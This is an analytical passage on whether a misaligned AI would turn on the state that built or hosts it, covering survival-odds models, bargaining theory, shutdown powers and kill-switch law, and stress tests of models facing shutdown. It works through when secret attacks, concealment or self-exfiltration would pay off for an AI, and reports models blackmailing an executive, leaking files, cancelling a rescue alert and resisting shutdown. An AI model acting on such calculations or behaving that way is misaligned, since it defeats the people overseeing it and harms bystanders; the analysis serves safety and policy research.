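Proximity alone doesn't determine which target the AI would attack first. In all four cases, the developer starts as the nearest and strongest obstacle, but attacking it is the worst choice in one case and the best in another.

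The open attack lowers the system's chance of survival mainly by raising alarm. Even if the attack were certain to disable the developer, that chance would be only 0.32, about half what it is if the system does nothing. An attack that alerts nobody is better than doing nothing if it works more than 70 percent of the time, and better than concealment if it works more than 90 percent of the time. But a little alarm is enough to make concealment better again. If the attack in the last row doubled the host government's chance to 20 percent, for example, the system's chance of survival would fall to 0.74.

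The numbers also support part of step 3, since the developer is the best target when all three parties are equally easy to remove. If the system could remove any one of them safely and secretly, removing the developer would raise its chance of survival to 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the host government and 0.63 for the rival. But the developer probably watches the system more closely than anyone else does. If a secret attack on the developer worked only 60 percent of the time, the system's chance of survival would be 0.53, compared with 0.65 for a secret attack on the host government that worked 95 percent of the time.

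Now suppose that the system tries to leave by starting a copy abroad. There is a 10 percent chance that someone notices and the developer stops everything. Otherwise, the copy has an 80 percent chance of lasting the year, whatever happens to the original. The chance that at least one of the two survives is then about 0.83, nearly as good as with the almost perfect attack. If the chance of someone noticing is 25 percent, the figure drops to 0.69.

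In reality, the chances would not be independent, because a worried developer would probably call the government. The example also assumes that the system cares only about surviving the year.

### Now or later

Continued service doesn't appear in the table because its benefits come later. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that plans over an indefinite future. At each step it earns one unit of reward and faces a 1 percent chance that people shut it down permanently. It values reward one step later at 99 percent of reward now. The AI can expect about 50 units if it never confronts its overseers. Confronting them at once makes it safe from then on, so it can expect 99 units minus whatever it loses in the confrontation. Confrontation is therefore the better choice unless the AI would lose more than about 49 units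 by it. Saklakov concludes that a capable, far-sighted AI would confront people unless strong alignment or institutions prevented it.

This conclusion depends mainly on the assumptions that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI chooses between confronting now and never doing so. Saklakov defends the second assumption by arguing that nothing in the model changes over time, so waiting only adds to the risk of shutdown.

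If a failed attempt means shutdown, the AI needs a better than 51 percent chance of success even when the attempt has no other downside. If its chance improves with time, waiting can be the best choice by far. Suppose an attack would have a 40 percent chance of success now and a 90 percent chance after 20 steps of good service. Attacking now is worth about 40 units and never attacking about 50. Serving for 20 steps and then attacking is worth about 76, even allowing for the chance that people shut the AI down in the meantime. If engineers were about to install much better monitoring, the AI's chances would instead get worse with time, and it might do best to act early. Predicting whether the AI will attack its developer soon therefore requires considering whether its chances are getting better or worse.

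Saklakov also argues that if an AI would lose nothing by confronting people, there can be no stable peace, because people who understood this would shut it down first. The argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but overseers would not know the incentives of an AI that concealed them.

### Bargaining with humanity or with one government

Conflict harms both sides, so even enemies often have reason to make a deal. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, explain that political scientists have come to see war as a failure of bargaining. Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies this theory to AI systems that are about as powerful as people and whose goals conflict with humanity's. Vastly stronger systems would risk little by fighting, so they would have little reason to negotiate.

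In the basic model, two sides dispute resources worth 1, and a war would destroy a fifth of them. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 0.4 from fighting. Any division that gives both sides more than 0.4 is better for both than war, so rational opponents should agree on one.

The two sides may fail to agree on a division if they disagree about who would win. When each side thinks it has a 70 percent chance, each expects 0.56 from war, and no division can give both that much. Goldstein considers such disagreement especially likely between people and AI. AI capabilities are hard to measure, nobody has fought such a war before, and either side may bluff. People may also refuse to believe that a machine could be an opponent.

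Bargaining can also fail when one side is getting stronger. Suppose humanity and the AI have 1 unit to divide each year for four years, and a war would destroy a fifth of every unit and leave the rest to the winner. Humanity has a 70 percent chance of winning a war in the first year, but only a 20 percent chance from the second year on. Fighting at once is worth 0.7 × 0.8 × 4, or 2.24 units, to humanity. If humanity keeps the peace, the AI might give it the whole first unit. But from the second year on, the AI could expect 0.64 a year from war and would insist on at least that much, leaving humanity at most 0.36 a year. Humanity's total would then be at most 2.08, which is less than it could expect from fighting at once. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humanity 0.6 every year, or 2.4 in total, but humanity has no reason to believe that the AI would keep to it once it was stronger.

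In this example, humanity has reason to strike first. Goldstein notes that the rising side may foresee this and attack before humanity does. That gives step 3 some support, because a developer preparing to shut a system down could provoke the attack it feared. But a conflict could equally begin with the state acting against the system.

Goldstein thinks the off-switch is particularly hard to bargain over. Whether the AI accepts one or people give it up, the side that concedes becomes weaker and can demand less in every later negotiation. Goldstein makes a similar point about Israel's dispute over the Golan Heights in 1967, where whoever held the high ground would have had a decisive advantage in any later conflict.

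Goldstein mostly treats humanity as a single party, whereas the four-step argument concerns one government. Focusing on one government helps step 3 in one respect, because only a few people control an off-switch they could bargain over, and many of them are in the state that developed the system or the state that hosts it. Peru's government, for example, would have no part in a dispute over the off-switch unless the system ran there.

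But defeating one government is worth much less than defeating humanity. In the bargaining model, the winner takes everything the war didn't destroy, but a system that defeated only the developing state would still face every other state. Those states would now be alert to the danger, like the host government whose chance of stopping the system rose from 10 to 60 percent. Similarly, a deal with one government wouldn't bind the others. The system may therefore have less reason to fight the developing state or to reveal itself in order to negotiate.

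A government's bargaining power also depends on whether the system could get what it needs elsewhere. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people and can't be hurt by them gives them resources only in return for what they contribute. If it could produce 70 percent of its full output without them, it would leave them at most 30 percent of the resources. When several groups can supply the same thing, each has to undercut the others and ends up with no more than it would have had without a deal. So if a system can get chips and electricity in six countries, none of them has much of this kind of leverage, including its developer's home country.

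This dependence affects step 3 in two opposite ways. If the system can run only in the developing state, that state is most able to stop it, and the system has the most reason to resist. But an attack that damaged the state's power stations or chip supply would also damage the system. A system that can easily move elsewhere has less to lose from an attack but also less need for one.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a misaligned AI has reason to limit its theft when people can move to territory controlled by a rival AI, because people who flee produce nothing for it. Even people who can't leave may keep part of what they make by threatening to produce only enough to live on. A country that the AI depended on might therefore be exploited for a long time rather than ruined suddenly. This protection lasts only while the AI gains from human work, and in Mohseni's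 model that gain disappears once AI can do everything for itself.

Goldstein points out that armies normally become weaker as they move farther from home, which helps keep the peace between distant countries, but sees no obvious equivalent for AI systems. So a country on the other side of the world from the developer gains little safety from the distance. The hosting state does face one local danger, because some data centers are inside cities. If its government used force against the machines, its own citizens could be the first people hurt, whatever the AI had chosen to attack.

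Goldstein also suggests that AI systems might start a civil war inside a country instead of fighting humanity as a whole. States with weak political institutions are especially vulnerable to civil war, and winning one could give AI systems a state of their own. AI systems would then have a reason to begin in a country with little ability to resist, even one that had never built an advanced AI system and could not switch one off.

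## Who can shut a system down, in which country, and at what cost

In the invented example, the developer had a 30 percent chance of stopping the system, the host government 10 percent and a foreign rival 2 percent. Nobody can measure the real chances, but much is known about who controls each means of shutdown and how fast it works. Step 2 holds for a particular system if the fastest and most reliable means are in the country that built it.

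### From a halt command to a power cut

The developer can usually shut a system down fastest, because it can end a model's processes without physical access to the machines. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The central system that does this, described in OpenAI's *Control Room*, connects to every research job in which a model produces output, including the agents that OpenAI runs for training and testing. OpenAI trains its models without internet access, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that the model has got online, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

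OpenAI also built Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room itself goes down. This matters for step 3 because, if the design works, a system that knocked out Control Room to protect itself would shut itself down. The system would do better to avoid triggering an alert, or to copy itself onto machines that Control Room doesn't cover.

The 35 seconds begin when a person or an automatic monitor decides to stop the job. Suppose the system is sending out one terabyte of model weights at 10 gigabits a second. The transfer takes about 13 minutes. If an alert and a halt order come as soon as it starts, only about 4 percent of the weights get out in 35 seconds. If the alert comes 15 minutes late, there is already a complete copy elsewhere, and halting the original doesn't affect it. Detection may therefore matter more than the speed of the shutdown, and people were late to notice the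 July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

Whoever owns the machines can also shut a system down. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, notes that most developers of the most advanced models do not own the chips they use. They often rent them from a cloud company, whose contract with them gives it the authority to cut them off. In January 2021, for example, Amazon gave the social network Parler about a day's notice before it stopped hosting the site, citing posts that encouraged violence. In an emergency a cloud company could act within minutes, because it controls the software that starts and stops its customers' machines. But it usually knows little about what a customer is running, so it would probably act only after a call from the developer or a government.

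A power company can disconnect a data center from the grid, but its computers may keep running. In July 2024, a power line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost simultaneously. This left the grid with about 1,500 megawatts more electricity than it needed, and its operators had to turn down power stations to keep the voltage from rising too far. Backup generators often have fuel for a day or more, and some data center operators are building their own power plants because a grid connection takes too long. To be certain of stopping such a site, technicians or police have to go inside.

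Power companies have little authority to cut off a customer because of what its software is doing. Texas's Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, requires very large new electricity users to accept disconnection in a grid emergency, but its purpose is to prevent blackouts.

Network companies can isolate a data center by disconnecting its cables. The system inside would still be running, but it could no longer copy itself elsewhere or send instructions outside. Large sites buy connections from several companies, and missing a single cable would leave the site connected. Isolation is much less useful if the system has already copied itself to other sites.

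### Where the machines are

To shut down most advanced AI computing, police would have to enter buildings in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and Chinese production data that, since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese report on Epoch's data, puts the American share of new computing power in the first half of 2026 at 78 percent. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, but many are less powerful models.

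Large sites are even more concentrated. All the major AI data centers that companies have publicly reported in Europe appear to have less combined computing power than a single cluster in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon shares with the American AI company Anthropic. This comparison comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. The paper adds that Australia, Italy and South Korea have no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips. Epoch estimates that a big Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A misaligned system that needs an enormous cluster could run in only a few places, and the American authorities could reach it in most of them.

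American companies also own machines abroad. Epoch estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch's figures on owners and on countries are separate, so they give only a rough upper limit on the share of the five companies' computing power that is outside the United States. If 72 percent of the world's total is in the United States and 10 percent is in China, 18 percent is everywhere else. Even if the five companies owned all of that 18 percent, it would be about a quarter of their computing power, assuming they own almost nothing in China. The true share is probably well below that, since governments and local companies own some of those machines.

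A machine abroad can be subject to more than one government. Epoch AI notes that current US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing outside China, with some limits on who they are and what they use it for. For example, a Chinese company could run a model it built in a Malaysian data center owned by an American cloud company. China, where the model was developed, can give orders to the Chinese company. Malaysia, which hosts the model, can send police to the data center. The United States neither developed nor hosts the model, but it may be able to make the cloud company close the account, which could well be the fastest of the three options.

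Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, find similar splits across the whole industry, from materials and chips to finished models. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions in this supply chain, but activity on Swiss territory accounts for only one. For Vietnam the figures are one and four. Liu and Turobov warn that neither connection by itself gives a government control.

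According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. Taiwan could limit how far a system expands over the following years by halting TSMC's exports, but this would not stop chips already in use.

Step 2 is therefore fairly accurate for an American system that runs on American machines, the most common case at the frontier, but much less accurate for a Chinese model that runs on rented foreign machines.

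### What governments can order

The US government showed in June 2026 that it could cut off users worldwide from an AI model with one order to one company. On June 12, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let the model identify security flaws and demonstrate how to exploit them. The department used export controls, which mostly restrict sales of sensitive goods abroad but can also restrict foreigners' use of a technology inside the United States. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreign nationals both inside and outside the country. Anthropic said it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill*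 (2026).

The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that the controls might also require Anthropic's customers to act, for instance if they had built the models into internal tools or autonomous agents. On June 26, the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, though Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the order as part of an ad hoc system of regulation. The department withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, after 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

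This is good evidence that the developing state can be a powerful obstacle, but the order concerned who could use the models. It didn't require Anthropic to stop running them on its own machines, where a system resisting its overseers would most likely be. Anthropic also cooperated, and its models didn't resist. If a system had locked the company's engineers out, a letter to the company would have had no effect until someone physically reached the machines.

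The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face's systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). One of the grounds is a "loss-of-control scenario", which Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, describes as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. This is much broader than the definition in the *International AI Safety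 Report 2026*, which requires that people have no clear way to regain control. The bill's broader definition would let the government act early, when a system may still be easy to stop.

A company that ignored a shutdown order would pay a fine of up to $20 million a day, which alone might not be enough to make it obey. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy estimate that starting a year late costs a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime, or about $1.4 million for each day of delay. If a forced halt cost about the same per megawatt, a company would lose around $14 million a day on a one-gigawatt site and $41 million on three gigawatts, so the larger company would lose less by paying the fine. In practice, it could probably obey the order at a much smaller loss by running an older model on the same chips, and few executives would want to explain why they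 had defied such an order.

Anthropic has circulated its own bill in Congress, under which the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web described the draft in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The revision that Anthropic promised concerns a part that would override some state laws. The main difficulty with going to court may be evidence rather than delay, since American judges can issue temporary orders within hours. A system that hid its aims, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, would leave the government with little evidence of imminent danger until the danger was obvious. The requirement would protect companies from officials who acted on weak evidence or for political reasons, which is a real concern when officials can shut down a whole business. But it would also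 make the government less of an obstacle to a system that was careful to hide its aims.

The Communications Act of 1934 lets the US president close facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers disagree about how much of the internet this covers, and Congress wrote the law with foreign enemies in mind.

In the European Union, the main power belongs to the European Commission, which can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it under the AI Act. The Commission may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and it can impose a fine of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the proposed American fine. But this is a procedure for regulating products, better suited to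 acting over weeks than within minutes. It also covers only the European market, so if the company and its machines are in California, withdrawing the system from Europe leaves it running.

China's rules on generative AI services, in force since 2023, let regulators order a provider to suspend a service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the case is serious. Regulators can also have other agencies block services from abroad. China's government has more direct control over the other layers too, because the state owns the main telephone, internet and grid companies. The Cybersecurity Law lets the authorities restrict communications in a particular region to deal with a major threat to public security, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves. Before that law existed, China cut most people in the region of Xinjiang off from the wider internet for about ten months after riots there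 in 2009.

European and Chinese AI rules cover a system least while it is still inside its developer's laboratory. The AI Act doesn't apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and China's rules for generative AI exempt organisations that develop a model without offering it to the public in mainland China. Governments could use their general police and emergency powers instead, and China could probably do so quickly, but officials would first have to know that something was wrong.

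Host countries often have even less warning. A country that provides land and electricity for a foreign company's machines may have no AI regulator. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, suggest that conflicts involving smaller powers could make a loss of control harder to detect and contain, though they call this the most speculative part of their argument.

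### Copies outside the developer's control

All these powers work best when a responsible company runs the system on machines it can identify. They do little about an open-weight model, which anyone can download, once people have copies.

Running a copy of an AI model takes far less computing power than training the model. Some of the largest open-weight models fit on a single server with eight advanced chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the world has computing power equal to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, enough for 2.5 million such servers, and the leading developers use less than half of it. A single copy could therefore run on less than a millionth of the world's supply, but it would not be very powerful on its own. It would need many more machines to do the work of a large team of agents, and it might need a whole data center,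 which is harder to hide, to train a better successor.

Some AI chips are already hard to trace. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. China also recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A government trying to find a hidden copy of an AI would be starting from records like these. Buyers of smuggled chips would also have good reason not to report anything odd running on them.

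In November 2024, METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, examined how far AI agents might spread by copying themselves without human help. Its analysis, *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, starts with agents that have obtained their own weights and enough money to rent or buy machines. METR estimated that if such agents captured 5 percent of the email fraud in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers, they would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They might set up shell companies to get past identity checks, or buy gaming chips from shops, and could then spread themselves over many small clusters. After consulting experts on online anonymity, METR concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of these clusters from the authorities. It found no decisive barrier to the agents growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human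 workers.

That analysis was about what agents could do once they were more capable than the models of 2024. In 2025, researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute tested the separate skills that replication requires, using a set of tasks called RepliBench. The best model could often rent cloud machines and copy weights out of a poorly protected system, but it had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. Much more capable models have appeared since then. The Hugging Face intrusion also showed that a model can get out of a test environment and into another company's systems, which is closer to METR's first step than anything in 2024. It wasn't replication, which would have required running a lasting copy on those systems.

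Vox argues that pulling the plug may not work because models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run in many data centers at once. But if the developer controls all those machines, it can stop them with a central command, as OpenAI says it can for its research. A hundred copies on such machines in ten countries may be easier to stop than one copy on a computer that nobody has identified.

Once a system has hidden copies, the power to stop each copy lies with the owners of the machines, the local police and the network companies, wherever they are. The developer may still be their best source of help, because it knows how the model behaves and can look for signs of it elsewhere. Step 2 then gives the system no special reason to attack the state where it was built.

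### When the response does the damage

The least disruptive response is to stop one model and leave everything else running, but even that can harm people who depend on the model. Axios reported that when Anthropic took down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, allied countries lost a tool they had been using for cyber defense. These countries hadn't built the models or taken part in the decision. If a hospital or bank relied on a single model for daily work and had no replacement, a sudden halt could hurt its patients or customers wherever they lived.

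Halting whole data centers would put more of the cost on the United States, because most of them are there. The country would lose income from the machines, and many businesses would lose computing unrelated to the misaligned system. A sudden halt could also disturb the power grid, as happened in Virginia when 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared, about as much as one or two very large AI sites would use. Operators could avoid most of the disturbance by shutting sites down in stages, if they had time.

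If copies of the system had spread widely, a government might consider disconnecting its national network. Egypt did this in January 2011, during the protests against President Hosni Mubarak. The government ordered internet providers to shut down, and most of the country's connections went down within about an hour and stayed off for five days. The OECD estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more, a rate equal to 3 to 4 percent of Egypt's economic output. The same share of American output would be around $3 billion a day, but the true figure would probably be much higher because the United States now depends on the internet far more than Egypt did in 2011.

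Egypt's government needed only a few telephone calls to shut down its internet because the country had a handful of large providers. The American network has thousands of operators and many more links abroad, so it would be harder to shut down and harder to restart. A shutdown would also leave every copy of the AI running on its own machine, able to reconnect once service returned, and would make it difficult for investigators to work together.

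*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the American think tank RAND Corporation, assumes that a rogue AI has already spread around the world and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat. It examines three responses that one country could in principle carry out quickly and by itself: shutting down the global internet, using a specialised AI program built to fight the rogue system, and setting off a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. The explosion, the most drastic of the three, produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can wreck electronics over a huge area.

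None of the three methods is reliable, and all could do enormous damage to people uninvolved in the crisis, according to Deep News' summary of the findings, *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025). The electromagnetic pulse from an American nuclear test 400 kilometers above the Pacific in 1962 put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. A pulse strong enough to destroy computers in protected buildings would also hit the power supply, hospitals and water pumps, and the data centers with the best shielding and backup power might be among the last things to fail. A specialised AI program would cause less physical harm, but people would have to trust a second powerful system to spread through the world's computers just after losing control of the first.

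These responses make one part of step 4 more plausible. A government that used a pulse to destroy most of the world's AI computing would have to aim it largely at the United States, where most of the machines are. America would then suffer a large share of the harm even if the system had never singled it out. Because this result depends on where the computing is, it would be much the same if a Chinese company had trained the system on machines in Virginia. It therefore supports the claim about the hosting state better than the claim about the developing state, although today the two are usually the same country.

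A foreign government might also attack without waiting for the system to escape. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate them. The project might give the rival overwhelming power if it succeeded, or produce a system that nobody controls if it failed, and either risk would be a reason to sabotage it early.

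A state could begin with spying and secret cyberattacks that spoil a training run. If those failed, it might openly attack the power stations or cooling systems that a data center needs, and finally the data center itself. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. They hope the threat alone would persuade states to hold back.

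Sabotage works best against a project housed at a few large sites, before the system has been copied elsewhere. It would be much less useful against scattered clusters, and a rival could easily misjudge how advanced or dangerous a project was. Any large cyberattack would also leave uncertainty about who was responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on an attack by rogue AI agents, identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. If a state developing AI blamed a rival for damage done by its own system, or the reverse, it might retaliate against the wrong party.

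If a rival did strike, the state that built the AI would be the first victim, whether or not the AI was misaligned. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends putting large data centers in remote places to reduce the harm to civilians. The largest one now running, Colossus 2, is in Memphis, a city of about 600,000 people.

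## Experiments on models that face shutdown or replacement

Stress tests can put a model in roughly the position the four-step argument describes, with someone about to shut it down. In 2025 several leading models did badly on such tests. Rates of harmful behavior have since fallen considerably, at least in the best-known scenarios.

### An executive, an affair and a five o'clock deadline

The best-known test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers invented an American company called Summit Bridge and gave a model the role of Alex, an agent that could read the company's email and send messages without approval. The emails revealed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and was going to wipe the system at 5 p.m. that day. In a message quoted by the technology news site VentureBeat, Claude threatened to send the board details of the affair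 unless Johnson cancelled the wipe.

The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and other developers. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed Johnson in 96 percent of runs. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. In one run, an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, avoided direct blackmail but wrote to Johnson's wife about the affair, posing as an automated security system.

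This version combined the threat of replacement with a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction. The researchers also tested each alone. When they told models that the replacement would share their goals, models still blackmailed Johnson. When they removed the threat and kept the conflict over goals, all 16 models leaked confidential documents at least some of the time. Some of these tests involved a military contractor and defense blueprints. A real leak of that kind could harm a country even if its government had never obstructed the model.

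In the most extreme version, Johnson faced a life-threatening emergency in a server room, and the model could cancel the alert that would bring help. Most models were willing to cancel it. The researchers called this setup "extremely contrived" and acknowledged a similar weakness in the whole study: "we forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". The 96 percent rate therefore measures how often a model chose harm over failure when it had few other options, not how often it would harm someone if it could appeal to another person or keep working until 5 p.m.

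An explicit instruction not to endanger people or use their private affairs as leverage cut the blackmail rate from 96 to 37 percent. Claude blackmailed Johnson in 55.1 percent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of those where it concluded that it was being tested. The researchers didn't assign these beliefs, so the two groups of runs may have differed in other ways. Even so, the gap is a reason to doubt low rates from any test that a model can easily recognize.

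### A model with an American goal

In some runs, the researchers gave Alex the goal of serving American interests, while Johnson wanted the company to take a more global direction. GPT-4.5's written reasoning in the server-room test included "continued American-focused AI guidance" as a reason to cancel the rescue. DeepSeek-R1 justified a leak by citing a "higher national security imperative".

GPT-4.5 thus treated a patriotic goal as a reason to let an executive of an American company die. That fits part of step 3, since the model acted against someone close by who could replace it, even though its goal favored his country. But the model did nothing to the American state, which had no part in the decision to wipe it.

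Evidence on whether it mattered that the goal was a national one is limited. According to a privately published summary by Sluijs, the leaks occurred under all eight goals tested, including directly opposed ones. If so, an American goal was not necessary for the leaks, though it could still have made them more or less frequent. This agrees with the finding that the threat of replacement was enough to produce blackmail even when the new system had the same goals as the old one.

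### The dispute over Palisade's shutdown tests

Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, ran a simpler test with a computer script in place of the executive. Thorstad (2026) describes its design in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Thirteen models worked through a list of math problems. Partway through, they received a notice that their next request for a problem would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted it as resistance if a model managed to answer further problems anyway.

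Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Thorstad points out that this isn't very surprising, because Palisade had told the models to finish the problems and had given them no reason to think the shutdown was important. When a message from the user told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. When a clearer message told models to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted their work, Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else.

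Critics argued that the models were trying to follow unclear instructions, not to preserve themselves. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting once the instructions explained how to comply. A participant in a one-week project at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, then repeated the test on OpenAI's o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with one of Palisade's original prompts, and in none of 100 with instructions like DeepMind's.

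Palisade replied by rewording its instructions to make them "unambiguous", according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. It also acknowledged that nobody has a robust explanation for why models sometimes resist, according to The Week's *AI models may be developing a ‘survival drive’*. Most models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt, which contains standing instructions that are supposed to outrank the user's. Unclear wording alone can't easily explain that result. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of the legal power to halt AI systems, puts the highest rate of resistance at 97 percent, even with an explicit instruction to allow shutdown.

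The critics explain most of the result, since models usually allow the shutdown when the instruction is plain and complete. But an instruction can outweigh a model's tendency to finish its task without removing that tendency. This matters for step 1, because a misaligned system would no longer give such instructions enough weight. Thorstad also objects that Palisade used a single task in which continuing harmed nobody, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The test provides little evidence on step 3, because a model could act only against the shutdown script.

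### Where the rates stand in 2026

Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has blackmailed anyone in the original test. Anthropic thinks the earlier models' blackmail came mostly from the first stage of training, on large amounts of text, and that later safety training failed to remove it. That safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, without the tools an agent uses.

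Anthropic tried to reduce the misalignment by training the model on examples of good behavior in scenarios close to the test, but the rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. When the same examples were rewritten so that the model also weighed its values, the rate fell to 3 percent. Anthropic got the same improvement from a much smaller set of conversations in which a person faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. This result is more encouraging because the model was not trained on anything resembling the test.

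The danger may remain even though the score has fallen to zero. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on artificial scenarios of this kind, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. According to the system card for Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's safety report on the model), as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic withheld its full results on these scenarios because the model often wrote that it was probably in a test, and the company did not trust its behavior to be representative.

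*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0 to about 7 percent when researchers suppressed the internal signs of this recognition. That is far below Opus 4's 96 percent, so recognition probably doesn't account for most of the improvement, although the suppression may have been incomplete.

These scenarios are also widely known, which makes them less reliable as tests. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), researchers repeated the blackmail scenario and one in which a model could send confidential files to a competitor. Every model refused to send the files, and the researchers concluded that a real test would need harder and less familiar scenarios.

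*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026) inserts a stop request into ordinary programming work instead of using the famous scenarios. It covers seven models and 63,000 trials, based on two sets of programming tasks and a collection of real developers' sessions. A model could stop, postpone, refuse, or first check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its trusted operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6 percent on the other and 1.4 percent in the developers' sessions.

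The researchers also ran a smaller experiment without the signature check, and another in which they hid an unauthorized stop request in a file that the model read while working. Stopping in response to the hidden request is a mistake, because anyone could have written it. The table shows the results for Terminal-Bench 2, the set of tasks with the higher failure rate.

| Model | Failed to stop, signature check available | Failed to stop, no signature check | Wrongly stopped on a hidden request |
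|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 always stopped when it could check the request, but failed to stop 23 percent of the time when it could not check. Suspicion may well explain those failures, since Fable 5 also ignored 31 of the 32 hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for almost anyone. Perez describes a real agent with the same weakness, which shut itself down and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed his display name to match the owner's.

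Some models kept going even after confirming that the request was genuine. In the developers' sessions, about 61 percent of the failures came after a successful check. The models often gave mundane reasons, such as putting the task first or having nearly finished it. In most failures on both sets of programming tasks, the model issued its next command as if nothing had happened.

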